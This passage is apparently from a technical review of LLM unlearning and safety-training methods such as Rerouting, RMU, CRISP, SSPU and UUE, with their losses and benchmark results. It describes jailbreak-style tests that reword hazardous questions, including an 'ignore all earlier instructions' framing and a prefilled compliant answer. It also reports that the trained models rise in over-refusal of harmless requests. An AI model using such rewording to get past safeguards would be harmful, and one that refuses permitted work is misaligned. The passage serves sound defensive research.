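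A cosine doesn't depend on vector length, so Rerouting needs no steering coefficient. Its loss also doesn't constrain the length of the hidden state on target text. Zou and colleagues found that this length often rose dramatically after training, although the loss doesn't reward the increase.

This method aims to stop models from carrying out harmful requests rather than to remove knowledge. Its target data consists of harmful requests and answers that comply with them. If a model already refuses such requests, the request puts it into a refusing state, and the loss then acts on the wrong hidden states. Deleting the request and keeping the harmful answer fixes this. Training also uses a retain loss, with a weight that grows as training goes on.

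Zou and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model carries out, for plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The average fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One attack writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model, and its success rate against the Llama model fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. That model's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, but it refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%.

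These results are strong evidence that training on hidden states could change behaviour with little loss of ability. They are weaker evidence of unlearning, since a model can refuse to explain something while retaining the knowledge. The tests also covered only single-turn conversations. In a separate experiment, Zou and colleagues trained models on one category of harm at a time and found that protection depended on how similar the test category was to the training category. Training on cybercrime alone generalised less well than training on a broad category such as illegal activities. A suppression loss, including CRISP's, acts only on the hidden states that its target data produces.

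### Why RMU's loss failed in the comparison

Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss in place of their own, and it failed to converge. They don't explain why, though they say elsewhere that RMU's steering coefficient needs extensive tuning. A mismatch of scale is one plausible cause. Their own loss always lies between 0 and 1, but the distance from a hidden state to a fixed point can be many times larger, so a learning rate and retain weight that suit their loss could easily be wrong for RMU's. They also describe the target in this test as a random vector of length 1 and don't mention the large multiplier that RMU normally uses. Ashuach and colleagues trained RMU successfully on two models, so the loss can work, and it probably failed here because it is sensitive to its settings.

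Two further variants in the same comparison draw a new random vector at every training step. Training worked when all the entries of the vector were positive, though the resulting model resisted attacks less well than one trained with Rerouting. It failed when the entries were centred on zero. A short calculation suggests why. For a random target $\mathbf{r}$, the average squared distance from a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ is

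$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{r}\rVert_2^2 = \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert_2^2 - 2\,\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}] + \mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert_2^2.$$

Only the middle term depends on the direction of $\mathbf{h}$. If $\mathbf{r}$ is centred on zero, $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}]$ is zero and the middle term disappears. Each step still pulls the hidden state in some direction, but the pulls cancel over many steps, and the only lasting effect is to shorten $\mathbf{h}$. If the loss first rescales both vectors to length 1, the shortening disappears too. If $\mathbf{r}$ has positive entries instead, its average is not zero and acts as a fixed target.

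### What whole-state losses leave to chance

Neither loss measures individual features. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions, with a harmful feature along the first and grammar along the second, and training moves it from $(3, 4)$ to $(8, -6)$. The two vectors are perpendicular, because $3 \times 8 + 4 \times (-6) = 0$, so the Rerouting loss is zero. Yet the harmful feature has grown from 3 to 8, and the grammar component has changed sign.

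Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a change is unlikely to raise the harmful feature this much. Still, whole-state losses work mainly by producing hidden states that the later layers were not trained to handle. That stops the model from giving a useful answer, and broken sentences like those in the RMU example are to be expected.

### CRISP's suppression loss

CRISP's loss depends on the hidden state only through the SAE's features. For one layer, Ashuach and colleagues define it as

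$$L_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D_{\text{target}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \in S}\big[a_i(t) + \lambda c_t\big]\Big].$$

The frozen SAE computes the activations $a_i(t)$ of the chosen features $S$ from the adapted model's hidden state. $c_t$ is the mean activation of all features at that token, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The loss averages over the chosen features at each token, then over the target tokens. CRISP computes this loss at each of its SAE layers and takes the mean.

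The term $a_i(t)$ drives the chosen features toward zero. While a feature is active, the gradient of this term with respect to the hidden state is a constant multiple of the feature's reading direction, and training pushes the hidden state the opposite way. The push is as strong at an activation of 0.1 as at 10, so training can switch a feature off completely, whereas a loss on the squared activation would push less as the feature weakened.

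Training, however, can change the hidden state only indirectly, through the weights. CRISP's adapters are in layers 3 to 9, while its SAEs measure features as late as layer 28. To lower a virus feature at layer 28, training has to backpropagate through 19 frozen layers and find a change near the start of the model that has the right effect much later. The loss gradient at layer 28 lies along the reading direction, but the hidden state there can also change substantially in other directions.

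#### The penalty on all features

The second term, $\lambda c_t$, is harder to square with the rest of the method. It has the same value for every chosen feature, so the inner average leaves it unchanged and the loss simplifies to

$$L_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D_{\text{target}}}\!\left[\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} a_i(t) + \lambda c_t\right].$$

Since $c_t$ is the mean over all features, the loss as printed penalizes every feature's activation on target text, including features for grammar and general biology. Ashuach and colleagues don't mention this penalty in their summary of CRISP, where they describe the loss as suppressing the selected features.

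The second term could be negligible, because it is a mean over thousands of mostly inactive features. CRISP's best settings for biology in Gemma-2-2B were $k = 30$ and $\lambda = 30$. The feature numbers in the published tables fit an SAE with 16,384 features. If all 30 candidates pass the ratio test, the first term gives each chosen feature a weight of $1/30$, or about 0.033. The second term gives every feature in the SAE a weight of $30/16{,}384$, or about 0.0018. Chosen features get both weights, so each counts about 19 times as much as an unchosen one.

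But far more unchosen features than chosen ones are active. Muhamed and colleagues report an average of 142 active features per token for a similar SAE. If each has activation $m$ and three of them are on CRISP's list, the first term is $3m/30 = 0.10m$ and the second is $30 \times 142m/16{,}384 = 0.26m$. On these rough figures, most of the loss comes from the second term, which penalizes every feature.

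The use of $\lambda$ in the experiments is another reason to doubt the printed formula. Ashuach and colleagues call it the intervention strength and search values from 10 to 50, with the weight of the whole suppression loss fixed at 0.01. In the printed formula, raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 50 increases the total weight on a chosen feature by only about 7%, but makes the weight on every other feature five times as large. That would be a strange way to control how strongly the method suppresses the chosen features. Either CRISP reduces the activity of features in general on target text, or the printed formula differs from the loss they ran. Anyone reproducing the method should check the formula against the released code before relying on it.

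If CRISP's training used the penalty as printed, some of the fall in WMDP scores could come from a general weakening of the hidden state on virology text rather than from precise suppression. An experiment with $\lambda = 0$ would separate the two effects, but the published search doesn't include that value.

### What a zero reading leaves behind

Even without the $\lambda$ term, a perfect suppression loss would not show that a feature's content was gone. The background section described a hidden state that moved sideways, so the SAE no longer detected the content. The same problem can arise when training follows the gradient exactly.

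If a feature has reading direction $(1, 0)$, a bias of −0.5 and writing direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, then its reading for a hidden state of $(2, 1)$ is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. The state's component along the writing direction, called its projection, is $2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 2.2$.

The gradient pushes the state along the first axis, against the reading direction. When the state reaches $(0.5, 1)$, the reading is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, but the projection on the writing direction has only fallen to $0.5 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 1.0$, which is 45% of its original value.

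ReLU is flat below zero, so once a feature is off, a small change to the hidden state doesn't change its activation, and the gradient from that token vanishes. The gradient of Rerouting's loss vanishes at a cosine of zero for the same reason. RMU's loss, by contrast, has a gradient until the hidden state reaches the target point.

The table compares this outcome with two other ways of editing the same state.

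| Edit | New state | Reading | Projection on writing direction | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Lower the reading to zero | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Subtract what the feature writes | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Remove the whole projection | (0.24, −0.32) | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

The third row shows the result of multiplying the writing direction by the original reading of 1.5 and subtracting the product from the hidden state. Setting a feature to zero as the model runs makes the same change. This leaves a smaller projection than training on the reading does, but the feature is still slightly on. The change in the last row brings both the reading and the projection to zero, but it alters the hidden state more.

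The remaining projection may still affect the later layers, which don't use the SAE. They take dot products of the hidden state with their own weights, and a weight vector close to $(0.8, 0.6)$ would still pick up a clear signal from $(0.5, 1)$. But some of that signal may come from other features whose directions overlap with this one, and removing all of it, as in the last row, would probably damage some of them.

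JumpReLU SAEs, such as those in Gemma Scope, can leave an even larger residue, because a feature with a threshold of 2 reads as zero even when its pre-activation is 1.9. Top-k SAEs allow another kind of false success. They set a feature to zero whenever $k$ others exceed it, so training could zero the feature by raising the others instead of lowering it.

A loss on the value before $\sigma$ would avoid the vanishing gradient. For example, it could penalize the value until it was a fixed margin below zero. A small disturbance would then be less likely to bring the feature back, but lowering the value further would also cause larger changes to everything that shares the feature's direction.

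Some experimental evidence supports the worry about zero. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* reports that Farrell, Lau and Conmy, who suppressed features as the model ran, found that setting them to zero was ineffective and that they had to push them to negative values. CRISP's loss can't reward negative values, yet CRISP brings WMDP scores close to chance. This may be because CRISP changes early layers, so the model may never form the virus signal that later layers need, while a run-time edit removes part of a signal that already exists. The penalty on all features, if it is real, could also explain the result.

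Training can also make the SAE less reliable. The SAE was trained on the original model's hidden states, and it stays fixed while the adapter changes them. The retain loss keeps benign hidden states close to the original ones, but on target data the only similar constraint is the final-layer coherence loss on a few sentences. The further the hidden states on target data drift, the less we can infer about the concept in a feature's label from an activation of zero. A useful check would be to train a new SAE on the adapted model and look for virus features again.

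A low loss on target text may also fail to carry over to questions that need the same knowledge. shirasko's *gemma-2-2b-it-crisp-baseball*, a public adapter for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, applies CRISP to up to five features per layer to remove knowledge of baseball. Accuracy fell from 84% to 40% on the training set of baseball questions, but only from 64% to 50% on the test set. After allowing for the 25% expected from guessing, about a quarter of the original knowledge remained on the training questions and nearly two-thirds on the test questions. About two-thirds also remained on test questions about similar subjects, so the adapter showed almost no selectivity on the test questions.

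These scores come from one adapter for one subject. They are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each set has only about 50 questions, so chance could move a score by several points. Still, the gap between the two sets is large enough to be a reason not to judge suppression by the data used to tune it.

### SSPU

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Xu Wang et al., EMNLP 2025) introduces SSPU, which works with the directions that features write to the hidden state instead of the features' activations. It uses features to choose a target for the whole hidden state and to limit which weight changes are allowed, so it is in effect a more guided version of RMU. Its loss has no term that lowers a chosen feature.

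#### Choosing two sets of features

Wang and colleagues score each feature $j$ by its squared activation, summed over the tokens in a text and averaged over the texts in a collection:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{N_{\text{target}}}\sum_{n}\sum_{t} a_j(n,t)^2, \qquad R_j = \frac{1}{N_{\text{benign}}}\sum_{n}\sum_{t} a_j(n,t)^2.$$

Here $n$ runs over the target texts in the first formula and the benign texts in the second. A feature qualifies if its ratio $F_j/\max(R_j, \epsilon)$ is above a chosen percentile of the ratios across all features. SSPU treats the $K$ qualifying features with the highest $F_j$ as relevant to the target, and the $K$ features with the lowest $F_j$ in the whole SAE as irrelevant. SSPU squares the activations, which gives more weight to features that are occasionally very strong, whereas CRISP sums them without squaring.

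To choose the layer, they suppressed the top 10, 50 or 100 features at each of six layers of the 26-layer Gemma model as it ran, and measured how far its WMDP cybersecurity score dropped. Layer 3 gave the largest drop, and deeper layers gave progressively smaller ones.

Because the target data covers cybersecurity and the benign data is WikiText, the method separates computing and security from everything else, which is a broader target than hacking. The top relevant features have labels about cyber threats, encryption and software vulnerabilities, but the top 20 also include national security, data centres and technology in general. Features in the irrelevant set have labels about profits, food, religious organisations and the name "Jones".

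#### From features to a control vector

SSPU puts the writing directions of the relevant features in the columns of one matrix and those of the irrelevant features in the columns of another. It then applies QR decomposition to each matrix, which replaces the columns with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space. The resulting matrices are $U_{\text{rel}}$ and $U_{\text{irr}}$. Multiplying a vector by $U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top}$ keeps only the part of it that lies in the irrelevant subspace, which is the space spanned by the irrelevant features' writing directions.

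For each batch of training data, SSPU draws a random vector $\mathbf{r}$ and turns it into a control vector of length $\gamma$:

$$\mathbf{c} = \gamma\,\frac{U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top}\mathbf{r}}{\lVert U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top}\mathbf{r}\rVert_2}.$$

The suppression loss is $\lVert\mathbf{h}_\theta(t) - \mathbf{c}\rVert_2^2$ on target data. This is RMU's loss with a more carefully chosen target $\mathbf{c}$. A purely random target has some component along cybersecurity directions, which works against forgetting. The projection is meant to remove that component.

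Two details of the published procedure weaken that reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as perpendicular to all the relevant directions, but applying QR to each matrix separately doesn't make it perpendicular. If the only relevant direction is $(1, 0)$ and the only irrelevant one is $(0.6, 0.8)$, QR leaves both unchanged up to sign, and the control vector has a component of size $0.6\gamma$ along the relevant direction. The experiments build the subspace from 1,024 features, and the model's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions. If each subspace had 1,024 dimensions and the two were otherwise unrelated, about 44% of the control vector's squared length would lie in the relevant subspace. Subtracting that part from the control vector would fix the problem.

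The other difficulty is that the printed algorithm draws a new random vector for every batch. If $\mathbf{r}$ is centred on zero, as in the paper's description of RMU, the control vectors also average to zero. The earlier calculation then applies, and the average loss is $\lVert\mathbf{h}_\theta(t)\rVert_2^2 + \gamma^2$, which doesn't depend on the irrelevant subspace. Over many batches, SSPU would just shrink hidden states on target text. Drawing one vector at the start and keeping it would restore the intended effect, and the experiment code may do that even though the printed algorithm doesn't.

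#### The penalty on weight changes

SSPU adds the usual retain loss and a penalty on changes to the weights. For a weight matrix that has changed by $\Delta$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lVert (I - U_{\text{rel}}U_{\text{rel}}^{\top})\,\Delta \rVert_2^2,$$

summed over the trained matrices. It measures the part of the change that lies outside the relevant subspace. Wang and colleagues train ordinary weights without an adapter, namely the matrices that expand the hidden state at the start of the MLP blocks in layers 1 to 3.

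Only the input side of such a matrix has the same dimension as the hidden state, so the projection has to act there. The penalty then favours weight changes that act mainly on the cybersecurity part of an incoming hidden state. This is a sensible way to protect benign text, because these changes have little effect on a token whose hidden state has only a small component in the relevant directions. However, the penalty doesn't limit how the output changes for tokens with a larger component. The relevant directions also come from an SAE at layer 3, while the matrices receive hidden states from slightly earlier in the model, where the same directions may fit less well.

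#### Results

Wang and colleagues compared SSPU with four other approaches on gemma-2-2b-it, the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-2B. Gradient Ascent trains the model to assign lower probability to target text. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) does the same but makes smaller updates as the model diverges from a frozen copy of itself. Feature steering subtracts a multiple of one cybersecurity feature's writing direction as the model runs. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

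| Method | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.59 | 56.83 | 43.75 | 49.20 |
| Gradient Ascent | 29.14 | 50.94 | 0.76 | 46.39 |
| NPO | 28.18 | 52.35 | 0.83 | 41.62 |
| RMU | 27.13 | 56.00 | 39.80 | 47.12 |
| Feature steering, strength 200 | 29.94 | 35.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Feature steering, strength 500 | 27.13 | 25.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
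| SSPU | 23.91 | 55.55 | 42.08 | 48.47 |

SSPU and RMU are clearly better than the rest, which either destroy the model's mathematics or break it altogether. The choice between those two is less clear. A model that guesses on all 1,987 cybersecurity questions would score between about 23.1% and 26.9% in 95% of cases. SSPU is inside that range and RMU is just above it. The original model was itself less than 13 points above chance, so there wasn't much room for methods to differ. On the benign tests, SSPU averages 48.7% and RMU 47.6%, a gain of about 1.1 points. (Wang and colleagues give the gain as 2.88%, which doesn't match their table.)

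RMU may also have been at a disadvantage. Both methods used a steering coefficient of 200 and a retain weight of 50, and both trained the same matrices in layers 1 to 3. Matching the settings makes the methods easier to compare, but RMU's best coefficient varied more than thirtyfold in Ashuach and colleagues' search, and they trained it in layers 5 to 7. Since SSPU changes both the control vector and the weight penalty, the comparison can't show which change produced its advantage. Given the doubts about the control vector, the penalty is a reasonable guess, though its weight in the total loss was only 0.0001.

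Wang and colleagues then reworded every cybersecurity question in four ways intended to get round safeguards. They posed it as a hypothetical, asked the model to play a professor helping a student cheat, told the model to ignore all earlier instructions, or placed the question inside a short story. With feature steering at strength 200, accuracy rose from about 30% to between 33% and 42%, close to the original model's accuracy on the unaltered questions. SSPU stayed at or below 25% on all four versions, and RMU did slightly worse than SSPU. Changing the weights therefore resisted rewording better than this form of steering did, though an attacker with a copy of the model could go beyond rewording.

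## Holding activations on benign data in place

Suppression losses apply only to target text, but an adapter changes the model's weights for every input. With a suppression loss alone, training could lower the activations of virus features on a vaccination leaflet as well as on a virology paper, and this would not increase the loss.

Developers limit changes to benign activations in two ways. Most add a penalty that grows as these activations move away from their original values. Others restrict the weight changes so that training can barely move the activations, even when moving them further would greatly reduce the suppression loss.

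### CRISP's retain and coherence losses

CRISP's retain loss has the same form as RMU's. It is the average squared distance between the adapted model's hidden states and the original model's on benign data. Ashuach and colleagues compute this at each of CRISP's SAE layers and take the mean. They don't need a second copy of the model in memory, because switching the adapter off gives the original model. The loss covers the whole hidden state, so it also protects information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

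CRISP's adapters stop at layer 9, and every later layer is frozen. If the hidden states leaving layer 10 match the originals on every token of a passage, the model's output will therefore be identical. In practice the match is only approximate, and later layers can amplify a small difference, so it is useful to measure the distance from the original hidden states at those layers too.

The coherence loss measures the same distance, but only at the model's final layer and on a different set of texts. Ashuach and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write these texts, which are 20 short factual explanations per subject. The biology set covers topics such as the immune response, vaccines and the cardiovascular system. The cybersecurity set includes network security protocols and malware analysis.

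This loss is less strict than the retain loss. It ignores the middle layers, so virus features can become less active there even on these harmless texts, as long as the last hidden state, which the model uses to predict the next token, doesn't change.

The full training objective is

$$L_{\text{total}} = 0.01\,L_{\text{unlearn}} + 0.99\,L_{\text{retain}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{coherence}}.$$

The first loss is an average of feature activations and the other two are squared distances over thousands of dimensions, so these weights don't make retention count 99 times as much as suppression. The balance also shifts during training. The adapter's product starts at zero, so at the first step the retain loss and its gradient are both zero, and only the suppression loss updates the adapter. After that, the retain loss opposes further drift more strongly the further benign states have moved.

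Suppose, as a simplification, that the adapter can't distinguish benign text from target text, so it moves the activations for both by the same distance $d$, and each unit of movement lowers the suppression loss by 1. Leaving out the coherence loss, the total loss changes by $-0.01d + 0.99d^2$, which is lowest at $d \approx 0.005$. A squared penalty is nearly flat near zero, so it always allows some movement when the two goals conflict. A penalty on the plain distance would hold $d$ at exactly zero here, because each unit of movement would add 0.99 to the total loss and subtract only 0.01.

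It's hard to say how much the coherence loss contributes. The published examples are about 45 words each, so the full set for one subject is probably under a thousand words, which is very little text to protect fluency across a subject. CRISP scored higher than RMU on biology fluency in Llama-3.1-8B (0.77 versus 0.56), but the two methods differ in many other ways. The hyperparameter search kept the coherence weight at 0.01, so it doesn't isolate the effect either. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the prompts for the fluency test and graded the results, so the coherence texts may resemble the test more closely than ordinary writing would.

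### Rerouting's schedule and retain data

Zou and colleagues change the weights of the two losses as training proceeds. At step $t$ of $T$, Representation Rerouting gives its suppression loss the weight $c_s$ and its retain loss the weight $c_r$:

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

The Llama-3-8B-Instruct run uses $\alpha = 10$ and $T = 150$. The weights start at 10 for suppression and 0 for retention, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and finish at 5 each. Early steps change the target activations with almost no protection for benign ones, and later steps partly restore the benign activations.

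The retain weight never exceeds the suppression weight, but retention probably has more influence late in training than its weight alone would give it. Target states that are perpendicular to their original values no longer contribute a gradient. The retain loss is also the plain distance rather than its square, so its gradient stays strong when the remaining difference is small.

Zou and colleagues' retain data for both of their main models includes UltraChat, a collection of ordinary instructional conversations, and XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated refusals. The Llama model already refuses many harmful requests, so they added examples of those refusals to its retain data to preserve correct behaviour that Rerouting could otherwise disturb.

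When Zou and colleagues removed the refusal examples from the retain data, the average success rate over six attacks fell from 2.5% to 0.6%. But the model's general ability also fell, and they kept the refusals in. Retain data limits the intended effects of suppression as well as the damage, so a method can look more effective simply because its retain data protects less.

Even with XSTest in the retain data, the altered models refused more harmless requests. Zou and colleagues tested them on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The Llama model's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, or 20 more refusals. Mistral's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, or seven more, which could easily be chance.

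Part of the increase may come from how they counted refusals. For the original models, they searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. For the altered models, they also counted answers with suspicious perplexity scores, since Rerouting tends to produce nonsense when it activates. This is a sensible way to find harmless requests that the method has disrupted, but it held the altered models to a stricter test. Their refusal rates were still well below the 10.6% for a Mistral model trained against attacks and the 20.6% for Claude 3 Opus.

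### When both goals can be met

An adapter can suppress a feature on target text without changing activations on benign text only if the two kinds of text give the edited matrix suitably different inputs. For a single linear layer, we can derive the exact condition.

Suppose the layer's weight matrix $W$ is the 3 × 3 identity matrix, so its output equals its input. A feature has reading direction $\mathbf{u} = (1, 0, 0)$ and no bias. The target input is $\mathbf{x}_t = (1, 0, 1)$ and the benign input is $\mathbf{x}_b = (1, 1, 0)$. The feature reads 1 on both, so its own value can't tell them apart. The following rank-one update can still treat them differently:

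$$\Delta W = -\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

The layer's output is now $\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ sets how much each input changes, and $\mathbf{u}$ sets the direction of the change. In LoRA's notation, $B$ is $-\mathbf{u}$ and $A$ is $\mathbf{v}^{\top}$.

| Input | $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ | New output | Reading before | Reading after |
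|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Benign (1, 1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Benign but not in the sample (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | (2/3, 0, 0) | 1 | 2/3 |

The update switches the feature off on the target input and leaves activations on the sampled benign input unchanged. It relies on the other two coordinates, which indicate the feature's context.

The size of the update depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two inputs. To do its job, $\mathbf{v}$ must satisfy $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t = 1$ and $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_b = 0$. Split $\mathbf{x}_t$ into a part parallel to $\mathbf{x}_b$ and a part $\mathbf{x}_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The parallel part contributes nothing to $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t$, so $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_\perp$ must equal 1. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and $\mathbf{x}_\perp$ has length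 $\lVert\mathbf{x}_t\rVert \sin\theta$, so

$$\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert \ge \frac{1}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_t\rVert \sin\theta}.$$

The $\mathbf{v}$ above is the shortest solution, which points along $\mathbf{x}_\perp$. Its length is 0.82 because the inputs are 60° apart and $\mathbf{x}_t$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. If the inputs were only 5° apart, the shortest solution would have length 8.1, and at 0° no solution would exist.

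A long $\mathbf{v}$ is risky because the same vector acts on every other input. An input of length $\sqrt{2}$ along $\mathbf{v}$ moves by about 1.2 in the 60° case and about 11.5 in the 5° case. The closer the benign data is to the target, the more an adapter may disturb text that resembles neither.

The last row of the table shows a milder form of the same problem. The input (1, 0, 0) is harmless but isn't in the sample, and its reading falls by a third. A retain loss computed on the sample would still be exactly zero.

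Adding that input to the sample fixes this case. The shortest solution becomes $\mathbf{v} = (0, 0, 1)$, which leaves both benign inputs unchanged and still switches off the feature on the target. But if the developer adds a third benign input, such as (0, 1, 1), no solution remains, because the three benign inputs span the whole space and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them.

Hidden states from real benign data will usually span the whole space. CRISP's biology set contains up to five million characters of benign text, or roughly a million tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. If the benign states span the space, no nonzero linear update can leave the outputs for all of them unchanged. An update can still approximately preserve those outputs if most of the variation in benign states lies in a small part of the space. A real model also has several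 edited matrices with nonlinear steps between them, which gives an adapter more ways to separate two contexts than this example allows.

### Projecting updates away from benign inputs

With a retain loss, the model has to learn a suitable $\mathbf{v}$ during training. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, object that such a penalty balances the two goals without restricting the directions in which the model may change. Their method, NSRU, rules out the harmful directions in advance.

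Methods of this kind start by running benign text through the model and recording the vectors $\mathbf{x}$ that enter a given matrix. They then compute the eigenvectors of the average of $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue is the average squared component of the benign inputs along its eigenvector, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that benign text uses most. With the first $m$ of these as the columns of a matrix $V$, the adapted weights are

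$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAP, \qquad P = I - VV^{\top}.$$

$P$ removes the protected directions from an input before the adapter acts on it. If an input lies entirely within those directions, $P\mathbf{x} = 0$ and the adapter adds nothing, whatever values training gives $A$ and $B$. In the three-dimensional example, protecting the direction of $\mathbf{x}_b$ turns the target input into $(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}, 1)$, which points in the same direction as the shortest solution. SSPU's penalty on weight changes instead favours updates that act on the target's directions.

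#### UUE

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, put a square matrix $U$ after the MLP blocks of selected layers. It starts as the identity and changes only by $\Delta U\,N$, where $N$ projects onto the directions that benign states hardly use. With the benign states as the columns of a matrix $H_R$, these are the eigenvectors of $H_R H_R^{\top}$ with eigenvalues below a threshold $\gamma$. The total disturbance to the benign states then satisfies

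$$\lVert \Delta U\,N H_R\rVert_F \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert \Delta U\,N\rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A smaller $\gamma$ gives a tighter guarantee but leaves fewer directions for unlearning. As printed, $H_R H_R^{\top}$ is a sum over tokens and not an average, so collecting more benign text raises its eigenvalues and tightens the constraint even if $\gamma$ stays the same.

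UUE sets its goals for target tokens without using SAE features. For each token, it finds a small addition to the hidden state that makes the original answer more likely, then aims for the negative of the resulting vector. A formula gives the best $\Delta U$ for these goals without gradient training. A variant, UUE-L, trains a low-rank update under the same projection. A weakness of the reversed target, which Rerouting's ReLU avoids, is that a vector with its sign flipped still carries the same information.

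On the smallest task in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, removing the projection by replacing $N$ with the identity matrix substantially reduced both general ability and the accuracy of answers about the remaining authors, and didn't improve forgetting. But UUE's final objective has no retain loss, so without the projection the only protection left is a general penalty on the size of the update. The experiment therefore shows that UUE needs information about benign data, but not that a projection is better than a penalty computed on that data. NSRU gives more direct evidence because it combines a projection with a retain loss, and Ju and colleagues report that both contribute.

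Wang and colleagues also tested UUE on WMDP, with WikiText as the benign data. In their MMLU average, they prioritized subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | UUE-L | 35.8 | 33.1 | 49.3 |
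| Yi-34B-Chat | None | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | RMU | 51.2 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | UUE | 45.2 | 27.4 | 71.0 |

UUE gives a better compromise than RMU in most of these comparisons, but its constraint did not reliably preserve general performance. Zephyr lost 12 points on MMLU while its biology score stayed 12 points above chance. The guarantee covers only the benign states in the sample, and WikiText probably contains little of the biology and computing that the questions test. The larger Yi model lost less than 2 points on MMLU but still answered 45% of the hazardous biology questions correctly.

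Wang and colleagues ran two further tests on TOFU with a small 24-layer model. In the first, they gradually reduced the number of WikiText passages in the benign data. Retention held up under moderate cuts and worsened when few passages remained, while forgetting hardly changed. In the second, they compared edits to different layers. The overlap between the model's answers about the remaining authors and the correct answers fell to 0.67 when they edited layers 1 to 6, compared with 0.92 for layers 10 to 15. Editing layers 18 to 23 kept those answers intact but left much more of the target knowledge in place.

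CRISP's adapters are also in early layers, which overlap the range that worked worst here, but the methods are too different for this to be evidence against CRISP. Still, the angle in the linear example depends on the inputs to the edited matrix, so the best layers probably vary with the subject and the model.

#### Choosing benign data close to the target

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, criticises earlier projection methods, including NSRU, for relying on general benign data, which leaves harmless knowledge close to the target unprotected. Ronchetti instead computes the protected directions from benign questions on the same subjects as the hazardous ones. For example, a benign question about checking a software patch matches a hazardous one about exploiting the flaw.

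Ronchetti finds that even such closely matched data leaves some dimensions free for unlearning. The measure is energy, the average squared length of the benign inputs. In the attention output matrices of the last quarter of the layers, the directions that hold 95% of this energy take up only 8% of the dimensions on average across four small models. At a 99% threshold with large sets of benign questions, between 27% and 73% of the dimensions remain free.

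A 95% energy threshold gives less protection than the figure suggests. Energy is squared length, so inputs with 5% of their energy outside the protected directions still have about 22% of their typical length there ($\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$), and the adapter can act on all of it. A 99% threshold reduces that length to 10%.

At the 95% threshold, Ronchetti's projected LoRA reduced the share of hazardous requests that Qwen3.5-4B answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, and accuracy on the matched benign questions stayed at 100%. With Gemma-3-4B, the share fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A second version, which edits the weights by formula, lowered WMDP cybersecurity scores from 41.1% to 39.1% in Gemma and from 38.4% to 31.5% in IBM's Granite. It removed about an eighth of Gemma's hazardous knowledge and half of Granite's, measured by how far their scores exceeded the 25% expected from guessing.

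Near-perfect scores on the benign questions are therefore less impressive than they look, especially for Gemma, where the edit also had little effect on the target. The linear example predicts this trade-off. A projected update can't act on the component of a target input that lies in the protected directions, and closely matched benign data tends to make that component larger. If a target input lies entirely within those directions, the update has no effect on it.

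#### Constraining the output instead

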